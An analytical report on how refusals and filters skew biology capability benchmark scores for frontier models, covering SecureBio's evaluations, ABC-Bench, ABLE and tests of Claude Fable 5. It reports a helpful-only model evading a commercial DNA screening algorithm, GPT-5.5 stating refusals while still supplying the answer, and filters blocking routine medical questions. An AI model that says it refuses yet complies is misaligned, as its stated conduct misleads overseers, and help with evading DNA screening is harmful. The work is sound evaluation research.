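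SecureBio now publishes its evaluation scores on a dashboard that covers nine model companies. It runs every evaluation with identical configurations, which removes some differences between models, such as unequal time to reason. But when it tests released models through the providers' ordinary services, differences in filtering remain, because each provider decides what its filter blocks.

### The World Class Bio ranking, scored both ways

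Refusals affect the ranking most on WCB, where the models' scores are close but their refusal rates differ. Three OpenAI models had higher refusal-corrected scores than GPT-5.5, and each refused about 16% of the samples. SecureBio reports their corrected scores, and we can estimate the raw scores from these. GPT-5.4's raw score is about 48% (57.2% × 0.84).

GPT-5.5's own score of 53.2% is harder to place, because SecureBio doesn't specify whether it is raw or corrected. SecureBio calls it the second highest of all the leading models it had tested. By corrected scores GPT-5.5 would be fourth, so that ranking must count refusals as wrong. But GPT-5.5 is second or roughly level with first on raw scores whichever kind of score the 53.2% is, so the ranking doesn't settle the question. The table shows both possibilities:

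| Model | Refused | Corrected score | Raw score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | about 16% | 63.2% ± 3.8 | about 53% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 16% | 57.2% ± 1.0 | about 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | about 16% | 56.2% ± 0.8 | about 47% |
| GPT-5.5, if 53.2% is raw | 4.9% | 55.9% | 53.2% |
| GPT-5.5, if 53.2% is corrected | 4.9% | 53.2% | 50.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads GPT-5.5 by 1.3 to 4.0 points on corrected scores but trails it by about 3 to 5 points on raw scores. The uncertainty over the 53.2% affects the size of each lead but not which model is ahead.

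The choice between raw and corrected scores matters more, because GPT-5.4 refused about 15 of the 96 questions (16%). Suppose GPT-5.5 would have got half of its own refused questions right. If its 53.2% is a raw score, GPT-5.4 would score higher on the full test if it could correctly answer more than 48% of the questions it refused. If 53.2% is a corrected score, it would need only 31%. GPT-5.4 got 57.2% of the other questions right, so it would score higher than GPT-5.5 if the refused questions were about as hard for it as the rest, and lower if they were much harder. SecureBio's published figures don't show how hard the refused questions were for GPT-5.4.

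GPT-5.2 Pro is a stronger candidate for first place. Its raw score is about level with GPT-5.5's higher possible score, and counting any refused questions it could have answered correctly would put it further ahead. But its uncertainty of 3.8 points is much larger than the other models', so a close comparison is unreliable.

### Refusals in conversation

SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 had more refusal training for biology than its near-zero refusal rates on three of the tests suggest. Three SecureBio scientists, with 36 years of laboratory experience between them, spent about 22 hours in conversation with the two checkpoints. The models recognised high-risk requests and usually gave general answers without practical detail. The filters were off here too, so this caution came from the models.

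When two of the scientists asked about their own areas of virology, the models refused so often that the models' knowledge was difficult to assess. On the HPCT, the later checkpoint had refused only one sample in a thousand. The scientists' questions differed from the test's, so this isn't a controlled comparison of formats. But it does mean that a static benchmark's refusal rate can't substitute for the rate in open conversation, even for the same checkpoint with the same filter settings.

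Outside virology, where refusals were less common, the later checkpoint consistently gave strong and accurate answers. When a scientist described a set of samples and a research aim, it proposed experiments that largely matched an unpublished follow-up study. But it also misread a published paper and kept repeating the wrong conclusion until the scientist pointed out the error. For virology, the conversations can only show a minimum level of knowledge, and the high HPCT score is better evidence of what the model knew.

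For its manual assessment of GPT-5.6 Sol, SecureBio used the helpful-only version, which removed this obstacle. Its scientists concluded that the model could give even experts meaningful help on dual-use tasks, although it still needed human input because its judgement was limited.

### GPT-5.6 Sol with and without refusals

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a limited group of trusted organisations on 26 June 2026. SecureBio had tested several checkpoints beforehand and presents results for two versions of one of them: the launch candidate, which OpenAI described as representative of the model it planned to release, and a helpful-only version. The API filters were off for both, so the main intended difference between them is the refusal training. This avoids the biggest problem in comparing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4, which is that those models also differ in knowledge.

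Two public documents give scores on the static benchmarks. SecureBio's summary has rounded scores for GPT-5.6 Sol on three tests, apparently for the launch candidate, and refers readers to a longer technical report for the full scores. OpenAI reports results for the "strongest reported configurations" on all four tests but doesn't say which version achieved each one.

| Test | GPT-5.5, April 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol launch candidate | GPT-5.6 Sol, strongest configuration |
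|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 52.0% | about 54% | 53.5% |
| MBCT | 56.2% | about 60% | 60.0% |
| HPCT | 64.7% | not in the summary | 68.4% |
| WCB | 53.2% | about 68% | 68.3% |

The launch candidate's figures come from runs without Codex, OpenAI's software for using a model as an agent. Neither document gives refusal rates or uncertainties for GPT-5.6 Sol, or separate static scores for the helpful-only version. We can still use the table to put a bound on how much difference the refusals made.

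OpenAI's wording suggests that SecureBio ran the helpful-only version on these tests. If so, that version can't have scored higher than the strongest configuration. On the VCT, MBCT and WCB, the launch candidate's score matches the strongest configuration's after rounding. The launch candidate's WCB score rounds to 68%, so it is at least 67.5%, and removing the refusals can have added at most 0.8 points. By the same reasoning, it added at most 0.5 points on the MBCT and practically nothing on the VCT. GPT-5.5's scores on these tests varied by 0.3 to 0.6 points between runs, so gains this small would be hard to tell from noise.

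This reasoning sets an upper limit on the helpful-only version's score but no lower limit. That version may have scored lower than the launch candidate, for example if the process that removed its refusals also slightly damaged its knowledge.

A gain of at most 0.8 points on WCB also suggests that the launch candidate refused few questions that it could have answered correctly. If both versions did equally well on the questions they both answered, the gain is *rb*, the refusal rate times the accuracy on the refused questions. With GPT-5.5's refusal rate of 4.9% and an accuracy of one half, the gain would have been about 2.5 points. Either GPT-5.6 Sol refused less of WCB than GPT-5.5 had, or it would have answered few of the refused questions correctly, or the helpful-only version lost some accuracy on the other questions. Comparing the versions on only the questions that both answered would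 test the last explanation, but neither document reports this comparison.

Refusal training seems most likely to affect a static score on the HPCT, because of the test's subject, but the two documents don't settle whether it did. Neither shows which version scored 68.4%. SecureBio reports that the launch candidate beat all earlier models on the other three tests, which implies that it didn't do so on this one. One possible reason is that SecureBio compared it with scores corrected for refusals, since older models such as Claude Opus 4 had refused most of the test.

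GPT-5.5 refused at most 0.1% of the questions on each of the VCT, MBCT and HPCT, so fewer refusals can't explain GPT-5.6 Sol's improvements of 1.5 to 3.8 points on those tests. The improvements must have another cause, such as better knowledge, better reasoning or a change in how SecureBio ran the tests.

### A second score for GPT-5.5 on World Class Bio

SecureBio describes GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 68.3% on WCB, as about nine percentage points better than GPT-5.5. That matches the 59.7% that OpenAI gives for GPT-5.5 in its own document on GPT-5.6 Sol. In April, SecureBio reported 53.2% for GPT-5.5, which would make the gain about 15 points.

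A different treatment of refusals can't account for the whole gap. Even if 53.2% was a raw score and GPT-5.5 would have answered every refused question correctly, it would have scored only 58.1%. With half of those questions right, it would have scored about 55.7%, four points below the newer figure. OpenAI may have changed the model between the April checkpoint and the release, or SecureBio may have changed its settings, questions or grading. Neither organization explains the difference.

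The newer figure of 59.7% would also put GPT-5.5 ahead of GPT-5.4, whose corrected score is 57.2%, unless GPT-5.4's score has changed as well. GPT-5.5's two figures differ by 6.5 points, which is more than its refusals could have changed its score on this test.

### Paired results on agentic tasks

SecureBio and OpenAI give separate scores for the two versions of GPT-5.6 Sol on ReproBAIT, an agentic benchmark. The agent receives a paper describing a biological AI tool and has to rebuild the tool from it. On average, the launch candidate's copies reached 82% of the original tools' published performance, and the helpful-only version's reached 85%. The scores are given without refusal rates or uncertainties, so the three-point difference could come from a few refusals or from ordinary variation between runs.

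The two versions differed far more on the DNA-screening task. The launch candidate refused it outright, while the helpful-only version set a new high score.

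## ABC-Bench and ABLE: agents that refuse DNA and protein design tasks

The DNA-screening task that GPT-5.6 Sol refused is part of ABC-Bench (Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark). Models with refusal training answer most multiple-choice biology questions, but several leading models refused some ABC-Bench tasks at least half the time, and three refused the screening task on every attempt, so they have no score on it. The benchmark's developers nevertheless claim that all the agents beat the median human expert. On ABLE, a related benchmark for protein design, GPT-5.5 sometimes said it would not help and then gave the answer anyway.

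### The tasks and the human baseline

Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Bench*, tested eight language models as agents, meaning that each model could run code, read the result and try again before it submitted an answer. The benchmark has three tasks:

- Fragment Design: the agent divides a long DNA sequence into pieces that a commercial supplier could make and that a laboratory could join with a standard method.
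- Screening Evasion: the agent designs pieces that suppliers' safety screening would fail to recognise but that a laboratory could still turn into the original sequence.
- Liquid Handling Robot: the agent writes code that makes a laboratory robot mix the ingredients and join the pieces.

All three could be steps toward a hazardous DNA sequence, but screening evasion is the most suspicious, because molecular biologists design fragments and program robots for ordinary research. Liu and colleagues suggest that companies could offer those two abilities at different levels of access and should restrict help with screening evasion for everyone.

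Each task has up to ten versions, which differ in details such as the DNA sequence, and every model attempted each task ten times. A program checks each submission against several criteria and gives partial credit for each one met, so scores run from 0 to 1. A score of 0.5 can mean that half the attempts succeeded completely or that every attempt met half the criteria.

For the human baseline, Liu and colleagues recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of molecular biology work and at least two years of Python programming. The biologists had up to five hours per task and couldn't use AI. Between 9 and 13 completed each task.

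These experts could probably have done better under other conditions. They had to write code for design work they would normally do by hand or with dedicated software, and they got no feedback between tasks. However, they received more guidance on method than the agents did, and the graders fixed simple syntax errors in their code before scoring it.

### Refusal rates and corrected scores

Liu and colleagues counted a sample as refused if the provider's API returned a refusal error, or if the agent cited safety concerns and submitted only a partial answer or none. They used a language model to find the second kind of refusal in the transcripts. The scores below are refusal-corrected, meaning they exclude all refused samples.

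| | Fragment Design: refused | Score | Screening Evasion: refused | Score | Liquid Handling Robot: refused | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 0.96 | 0% | 0.39 | 0% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 52% | 0.71 | 90% | not given | 0% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 0.70 | 100% | none | 0% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58% | 1.00 | 100% | none | 0% | 0.90 |
| GPT-5.4 | 28% | 0.91 | 100% | none | 10% | 0.73 |
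| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0% | 0.94 | 0% | 0.78 | 0% | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0% | 0.76 | 0% | 0.57 | 0% | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1% | 0.75 | 1% | 0.44 | 0% | 0.73 |
| Human experts (mean) | | 0.33 | | 0.22 | | 0.20 |

Only OpenAI and Anthropic models refused more than 1% of attempts at any task. Liu and colleagues worded the Screening Evasion prompt to conceal its purpose, and they write that these companies' newer models recognized that the task was dual-use and refused. That may be right, but the reported refusal rates combine API errors with refusals by the agent. An API filter could have stopped some attempts before the model inferred anything about the task, as happened in Wintermute and colleagues' tests of research agents.

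Refusals hardly affected the robot task, but a laboratory experiment showed another reason why a benchmark can understate ability. Liu and colleagues had OpenAI's o4-mini-high write code for a real robot, and a human assistant passed any error messages back to the model until the code ran. All three attempts assembled the DNA correctly, a higher success rate than the model had in simulation. Liu and colleagues suspect the model didn't always check its work thoroughly in the simulator.

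### Fragment Design with the refusals counted

Claude Opus 4.6 has the highest Fragment Design score, 1.00, which SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* describes as "a perfect score across all runs". The model refused 58% of the samples, so the score applies only to the other 42%. The table adds the raw scores and the ranges for the full scores of the four models that refused the most.

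| | Corrected score | Raw score | Possible full score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.42 to 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.66 | 0.66 to 0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 | 0.34 | 0.34 to 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 0.35 | 0.35 to 0.85 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first among the eight models on corrected scores but sixth on raw scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6's corrected score is more than twice the experts' mean of 0.33, but its raw score is only 0.02 above that mean, a negligible lead given the mean's standard error of 0.12.

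The median expert must have scored close to zero, well below the mean of 0.33. Liu and colleagues report that Kimi K2.5, with a score of 0.75, outscored 58% of the experts (7 of 12), while Qwen3.5, with 0.76, outscored 92% (11 of 12). Four experts must therefore have scored about 0.75. The twelfth must have scored 1.00, because even Claude Opus 4.6's perfect score outscored only 11. Those five scores add up to about 4.0, which is the total for the whole group (12 × 0.33), so the other seven experts must have scored close to zero. This distribution also reproduces the published standard error.

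A model therefore needs hardly any credit to beat the median expert on Fragment Design, and all eight did so even on raw scores. Refusals matter more for the comparison with the best experts. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each outscored 11 of the 12 experts on corrected scores but only seven on raw scores.

Refusals alone can't explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lower than the older Claude Sonnet 4. Sonnet 4.6 could have reached at most 0.85, even with perfect answers to everything it refused, while Sonnet 4 scored 0.96 without refusing anything. The gap is too large to be ordinary variation between runs. Either the newer model is worse at this task, or it held back on some samples without citing safety. Those answers would count as poor attempts and lower the corrected score.

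Because every model attempted the task ten times, the results of individual runs could narrow these ranges. Liu and colleagues mention that some models refused a sample in certain runs and completed it in others. For those samples, the completed runs are good evidence of how the model would have done in the refused ones, since the DNA sequence and instructions were the same. An evaluator could average the completed runs for each sample, then average across samples. A model's performance would remain unknown only on the samples it refused all ten times. Claude Opus 4.6's score of 1.00 would be close to its score on the full set if it answered every sample at least a few times, but if it always refused the same 58%, the score would not measure its performance on those samples.

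Liu and colleagues mark a score as low-confidence when a model refused at least half of the samples. GPT-5.4 refused 28%, so its score of 0.91 is not marked. SecureBio's charts for GPT-5.5 would show a score with that refusal rate as a faint point.

### Screening Evasion and the claim about the median expert

The three models that refused all of Screening Evasion could have full scores anywhere from 0 to 1, which makes it impossible to compare successive models from one company. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.39, higher than 54% of the experts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 has no score. The newer model could be much better at the task, equally good or worse.

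GPT-5.6 Sol shows that a score left blank by refusal can hide high capability. The launch candidate refused the task, but SecureBio reports that the helpful-only version, which set the record, got past one commercial screening algorithm on the large majority of attempts. SecureBio adds that the method was already known and would be inconvenient for an attacker to use, so the record doesn't mean the model found a practical way around DNA suppliers' safeguards.

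In their abstract, Liu and colleagues state that all the agents they tested outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. Eight agents and three tasks make 24 combinations, 20 of which have a published score. The claim is correct for all 20, even if refusals count as zero. For three of the other four, the raw score is zero, which can't exceed the median expert's score. The fourth is Claude Opus 4 on Screening Evasion, whose score is missing from the published table because the agent answered only about a tenth of the samples.

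Only four of the eight agents have therefore been shown to beat the median expert on all three tasks: Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. It would be accurate to claim that every agent beat the median expert on every task for which it has a score. SecureBio repeats the broader claim in its summary for general readers without mentioning refusals.

Half of the agents have no score on Screening Evasion, including the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the comparison. SecureBio argues that this task may be the most relevant of the three for biosecurity, because the human experts were most competitive on it and it depends less on programming skill.

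Because models scored lowest on Screening Evasion, Liu and colleagues also conclude that they are good at applying established methods but weaker at solving new problems creatively. All four models with scores did worse on Screening Evasion than on the other tasks, except that Qwen3.5 scored 0.57 on both Screening Evasion and the robot task. But two of the four are open-weight models that scored only 0.75 and 0.76 on Fragment Design, and a third, Claude Sonnet 4, is an older model. The conclusion may not hold for Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, which could have done better or worse on Screening Evasion than any of the four.

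### GPT-5.5 on ABC-Bench

With OpenAI's filters off, GPT-5.5 partly or completely refused 23% of the Screening Evasion samples, which left enough answers for a score. GPT-5.4 had refused every sample in the runs by Liu and colleagues. SecureBio reports that GPT-5.5 matched or exceeded GPT-5.4 on all three tasks without setting a record on any. On Screening Evasion, this comparison is weak evidence about ability, because if refusals count as zero, any credit would put GPT-5.5 ahead.

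GPT-5.6 Sol's launch candidate then refused the task, again with the filters off. This suggests that OpenAI's refusal training became stricter between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. A change in the task could also explain part of the difference, since OpenAI calls the later version "Advanced Screening Evasion". Leaving aside the helpful-only version, GPT-5.5 has a score on this task, but GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not.

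SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 usually submitted a partly correct answer even when it refused to help with Screening Evasion. A partly correct answer isn't necessarily dangerous, because it can earn credit for meeting ordinary requirements, such as keeping the DNA pieces within suppliers' size limits, without getting past any screening.

GPT-5.5 also scored lower because it made simple mistakes with the tools, such as submitting code with wrong indentation. SecureBio's reviewers noticed these mistakes but thought its biological reasoning was strong. Wrong indentation was one of the errors that the graders had fixed for the human experts.

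### ABLE and answers inside refusals

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* introduced a benchmark of how well agents use biological AI models (BAIMs), specialised programs such as AlphaFold3, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The benchmark follows one dual-use protein design project through nine tasks, ABLE0 to ABLE8. In ABLE0, the agent plans the whole project. In the other eight, it carries out single steps, such as preparing a file that describes a protein's structure (ABLE2), choosing a suitable design program (ABLE5) and ranking finished designs (ABLE8). A language model grades the plan with a rubric, and most of the other tasks have reference answers.

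SecureBio ran GPT-5.5 at least 20 times on each task and other models ten times. GPT-5.5 refused a large share of the runs on most tasks. SecureBio judged GPT-5.5's refusal-corrected scores to be similar to those of other leading models, but warned that the few remaining runs were a weak basis for conclusions.

Some of the refusals contained correct answers. In one run of ABLE5, GPT-5.5 said that it couldn't recommend a design program for the stated purpose. It then listed several suitable programs as general information, including correct answers to the question it had declined, and named one that would fit a harmless version of the project. In some runs of ABLE2, the model said it was refusing but kept using the tools and completed part or all of the task. In many runs of ABLE0, it refused to plan the project, searched the web and offered an "alternative" plan that met many of the criteria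 for the original one.

SecureBio noticed the effect in GPT-5.5's scores on ABLE0, ABLE2 and ABLE5, where raw accuracy was higher than the share of runs the model hadn't refused. If refused runs earned no credit, a model that answered 30% of runs could score at most 30%. The clearest case is ABLE0, where GPT-5.5 stated a refusal in every run. The task therefore has no refusal-corrected score, and its raw score, which is above zero, comes entirely from refused runs.

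### How each scoring rule treats such a run

With *r* and *a* as before, let *q* be the average score a grader would give the refused runs if it ignored the refusal statements. An evaluator can count refused runs as zero, score them on their content, or leave them out.

A hypothetical model has ten runs. It answers in six, with an average score of 0.8. It states a refusal in the other four, but two of these still contain a complete answer, one contains half an answer and one contains no answer, so *q* is 0.625.

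| Treatment of refused runs | Formula | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as zero | (1 − *r*)*a* | 0.48 |
| Give credit for their content | (1 − *r*)*a* + *rq* | 0.73 |
| Leave them out | *a* | 0.80 |

SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5 uses all three rules. Its ABC-Bench chart shows scores both with refusals counted as zero and with refusals left out. For ABLE, the raw accuracy includes any credit that refused runs earned, while the corrected accuracy excludes every run with a refusal statement, even if the model went on to complete the task. The report therefore uses "raw" for two different scores, which in the invented example would be 0.48 under the ABC-Bench rule and 0.73 under the ABLE rule.

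ABC-Bench and ABLE also define refusal differently. On ABC-Bench, Liu and colleagues don't treat a run as a refusal if the agent cites safety but submits a complete answer, and they count the run's score in full. ABLE's corrected score excludes any run that contains a refusal statement. A model that often objects and then complies would therefore have a higher refusal rate on ABLE than on ABC-Bench, even if it behaved the same way on both.

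Giving credit for content is the best of the three rules for estimating ability, because a correct answer is evidence of knowledge even when it comes after a refusal. It also narrows the range for the full score. When refusals count as zero, the invented model's full score could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.88. With credit for content, its refused runs earn 2.5 of the 4 points available, which raises the lower limit to 0.73, provided the model would have done at least as well on those runs without refusing. On ABLE0, all of GPT-5.5's answers came with refusals, so the content of those responses is the only evidence of what the model could do.

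The same rule also better reflects what a user receives. Someone who asks for help with a protein design gets the whole response, including anything useful that follows the apology. Counting refusals as zero, or reporting only a refusal rate, makes the safeguards look more protective than they were. A grader's score is still an imperfect measure of harm, because a list of well-known design programs can earn full marks on ABLE5 even though a competent researcher could find the same names in a review article.

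In its summary of SecureBio's findings, OpenAI reports that the high refusal rate limited the ABLE analysis but does not mention the answers that some refusals contained. OpenAI had also given the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation a checkpoint of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals to use in biological testing. Access to a similar checkpoint would have let SecureBio score GPT-5.5 on the ABLE tasks that the model mostly refused.

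GPT-5.6 Sol's results have a similar gap. SecureBio describes them as the best so far on every ABLE task the model attempted, but the model refused the highest-level planning steps. An inexperienced user would gain the most from help with planning, because without a plan they would not know which other steps they need.

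## Claude Fable 5: one model, several scores

OpenAI switched its filters off when SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Most outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had to leave its filters on, and these blocked most biology questions. Some testers counted each blocked question as a failure, while others let a second model answer it. On one science test, this choice changed Fable 5's score by almost 38 percentage points.

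### What happened to a blocked request

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted for approved organisations. Fable 5's filters, which Anthropic calls classifiers, screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. Earlier filters had covered only a narrow set of questions related to bioweapons. Anthropic was no longer certain that this was enough, and it chose to release the model early with overly broad filters rather than later with precise ones. For the time being, Fable 5 would pass "most requests related to biology and chemistry" to Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's next most capable model.

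This fallback was automatic only in Anthropic's own apps. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, explains that most evaluators used the API, where the same request produced only a refusal. To have Opus 4.8 answer instead, testers had to name it as the fallback model in the request, according to the June edition of Anthropic's developer guide *Refusals and fallback*.

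Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* explains that the API returns a refusal as a successful response rather than an error. The text is often empty, and a separate field gives "refusal" as the reason the response stopped. A grading program that checks only for errors would therefore mark the blank answer wrong.

Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure depends mostly on what people use the model for. If 4% of sessions involve biology and the filters block all of them, the filters trigger in only 4% of sessions, but the refusal rate on a biology benchmark would be 100%.

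### Scores with and without the second model

According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the API refused so many biology and cybersecurity questions that the company ran Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback. Vals AI also calculated scores with every refusal counted as a failure, and *Claude's Benchmark Problems* gives both versions. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% and ranked second with the fallback, but scored 55.56% and ranked 94th when refusals counted as failures. Its overall score on the Vals Index fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, because few of the index's tasks triggered the filters.

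On GPQA Diamond, Fable 5's own correct answers account for 55.56 points of the combined score, so Opus 4.8 must have contributed the other 37.62, or about two-fifths of all the correct answers. Opus 4.8 must therefore have answered between 37.6% of the questions, if it got all of its share right, and 44.4%, if Fable 5 did. This means Fable 5 was right on at least 89% of the questions it answered, a refusal-corrected score that isn't reflected in its 94th-place ranking.

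The score with fallback is also a useful lower limit on Fable 5's ability if the model would have done at least as well as Opus 4.8 on the blocked questions. This assumption is reasonable, since Anthropic blocks these subjects because it considers Fable 5 more capable in them. Fable 5's full score on GPQA Diamond would then be between 93.18% and 100%, whereas the raw score alone would leave a range of about 40 points.

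This lower limit is much less useful on a test of dangerous biology. If the filter blocks every question, the score with fallback is Opus 4.8's score, and a reader could wrongly conclude that Fable 5 knows no more dangerous biology than the older model. Anthropic avoids this problem in its own risk tests by using Mythos 5.

Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before the launch and also included the fallback answers in its scores. Fable 5 came first on the company's Intelligence Index, which combines ten tests, with a score of 64.9. Opus 4.8 answered roughly 8% of the tasks, most of them science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, one of the ten tests, the filters blocked 9% of the questions, and the combined score of 53% was the highest yet recorded. Opus 4.8 contributed at most nine points of that, so Fable 5's raw score was between 44% and 53%.

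The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, an agentic benchmark, separated the tasks that Fable 5 had completed alone from those in which Opus 4.8 had taken part. They had to search the logs to do so, because Claude Code, Anthropic's software for running the model as an agent, recorded each switch in a separate log entry and not in the answer. These are the pass rates:

| | Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
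|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that Fable 5 completed alone | 22.8% | 23.8% | 15.8% |
| Tasks that fell back to Opus 4.8 | 17.6% | not given | not given |
| All tasks | 22.0% | 24.0% | not given |

On the tasks it completed alone, Fable 5 was well ahead of Opus 4.8 and about level with GPT-5.5. The 17.6% can't be attributed to either Claude model alone, because a task could switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 partway through.

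The evaluators reported that Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks, but that figure doesn't fit the pass rates. If 35% of tasks had fallen back, the overall pass rate would be 21.0%. It was 22.0%, which implies that only about 15% did. The evaluators may have left out some refused tasks or weighted the tasks unequally.

Data retention, like refusals, was an obstacle to outside testing. Anthropic required all users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days, and the ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its private reasoning test under that condition. Organisations with secret biology questions would also have to either accept the condition or not run their tests.

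### Eight biomedical benchmarks

Okonkwo and colleagues tested Fable 5 in July 2026, after Anthropic had suspended and then restored access to the model. They put 6,845 questions from eight benchmarks to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5. A program compared the answers with a fixed key, so no second model was used to grade them. They counted a response as a refusal if the API reported one or if the text contained certain stock phrases.

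Fable 5 refused 1,945 questions, or 28%. All the refusals were on six benchmarks, where its refusal rates ranged from 8.0% to 99.4%. The raw scores marked "about" and the corrected RareBench score come from the study's other figures.

| Benchmark | Questions | Refused | Raw score | Corrected score | Best of the other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing exam) | 1,273 | 17.4% | 79.7% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
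| PubMedQA (questions on research abstracts) | 1,000 | 20.0% | 65.0% | 81.3% | 76.6% |
| MedXpertQA Text (specialist exams) | 2,450 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 66.1% | 54.6% |
| MedXpertQA MM (specialist exams with images) | 400 | 8.0% | about 74% | 80.2% | 67.2% |
| PathVQA (tissue images) | 171 | 41.5% | about 17% | 29.3% | 21.6% |
| RareBench (rare diseases) | 1,122 | 99.4% | 0.36% | about 67% | 27.7% |

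Okonkwo and colleagues conclude that Fable 5's main limitation in biomedicine is "willingness to engage", not capability. They write that leaving out refusals moves the model from last place to first on every benchmark with a notable refusal rate. This is true of MedQA and PubMedQA, but on PathVQA the model moved from second to first, and it led on both MedXpertQA tests even with refusals counted as wrong.

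Okonkwo and colleagues expected more refusals on open-ended questions than on multiple-choice ones, but found that question format didn't predict refusals. This is probably because the refusals came more from Anthropic's filters than from the model's own responses.

### Does Fable 5 know more than the other models?

Okonkwo and colleagues compare Fable 5's score on the questions it answered with the other models' scores on the full benchmarks. This doesn't matter much for MedXpertQA, because even if Fable 5 had got every refused question wrong, it would still have led by about three points on the text version and more than six on the version with images.

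If Fable 5 had answered every MedQA question, it could have scored anywhere from 79.7% to 97.2%. The other three models scored between 94.3% and 96.0%, within that range. Okonkwo and colleagues report that 222 of Fable 5's 258 misses were refusals and 36 were wrong answers, and that the other three models all answered 215 of those 258 questions correctly. Even if the 215 included all 36 questions that Fable 5 got wrong, all three models answered at least 179 of the 222 refused questions (81%) correctly.

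A filter that blocked MedQA questions at random would have produced a similar figure, because MedQA is easy for these models in general. Their error rates add up to less than 15%, so all three must have answered at least 85% of the exam correctly. The refused questions were therefore about as easy as the rest, not unusually easy. If Fable 5 had answered nine-tenths of them correctly, its full score would be about 95%, level with the other models.

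The published numbers also give a range for GPT-5's score on the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered. GPT-5 got about 1,222 of the 1,273 MedQA questions right, including between 179 and 222 of those that Fable 5 refused. That leaves 1,000 to 1,043 correct answers on those 1,051 questions, or 95.1% to 99.2%. Fable 5's 96.6% is within that range, so GPT-5 may have done better or worse than Fable 5 on the same questions. Okonkwo and colleagues could settle this without new tests by scoring each model on the questions both answered.

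They also report that the other models all correctly answered 83.3% of the questions Fable 5 missed on MedQA, 34.6% on PubMedQA and 13.0% on MedXpertQA Text. They take this to mean that the misses on the last two look more like hard questions. That is true of the misses as a whole, but not necessarily of the refusals. Refusals made up 86% of the misses on MedQA, 57% on PubMedQA and only about 29% on MedXpertQA Text, where Fable 5 answered many questions wrongly. The other models also made more mistakes on the two harder tests, so all three got fewer of the same questions right.

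Fable 5 refused basic science questions much more often than others. Step 1 of the US medical licensing exam, which covers basic science such as anatomy and pharmacology, made up 92.3% of the MedQA refusals but only 45.1% of the answered questions. That works out to refusals on about 30% of the Step 1 questions and 3% of the others. On MedXpertQA MM, 62.5% of the refusals were in the "Basic Science" category, compared with a baseline share of 13.6%. The corrected scores therefore cover less basic science and more clinical judgement than the original benchmarks.

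### Why the study found no fallback

Okonkwo and colleagues expected Opus 4.8 to answer the blocked questions, because Anthropic's launch documentation described this fallback. Instead, the API listed Fable 5 as the model for all 1,945 refused questions. They concluded that the refusals don't follow the documented mechanism.

The result fits the API's default settings. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that API customers must set up the fallback themselves, and Okonkwo and colleagues don't mention doing so. Without it, the API is supposed to return a refusal under Fable 5's name. The raw scores therefore measure what a developer with the default settings would have received. Someone who asked the same questions in an app would usually have received an answer from Opus 4.8.

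The refused responses on MedXpertQA Text also fit Anthropic's description. Of the 305, 266 contained no text and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning. The current edition of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* says that a filter can stop a response before any text appears or partway through, and that developers should discard the incomplete text. In the 39, Fable 5 had started to answer, so the model itself had not refused. These partial answers probably add little to its score, because Okonkwo and colleagues told the models to put their final answer on the last line.

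Anthropic's biology filter is the most likely cause of the refusals, even though the questions were harmless and the study leaves the cause open. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) confirms that the company deliberately launched the model with "almost all biology queries blocked". Okonkwo and colleagues note that anatomy questions and routine diagnoses look nothing like Anthropic's example of a dangerous request, which involved changes to a virus's outer shell, but the filter covered much more than that example. They also note that the refusal rates were far above 5%, but that figure refers to sessions of all kinds.

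### The RareBench figures

In RareBench, a model suggests ten diagnoses for each patient with a rare disease, and the main score is how often the first suggestion is right. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases and gave one unreadable response, which left six answers.

The 0.36% that Okonkwo and colleagues report for Fable 5 is a raw score, since it matches four correct answers out of all 1,122 cases. They describe it as computed on those six answers, but even one correct answer out of six would give 17%. The corrected score, four out of six, would be about 67%, but six answers are far too few for a comparison with GPT-5's 27.7%.

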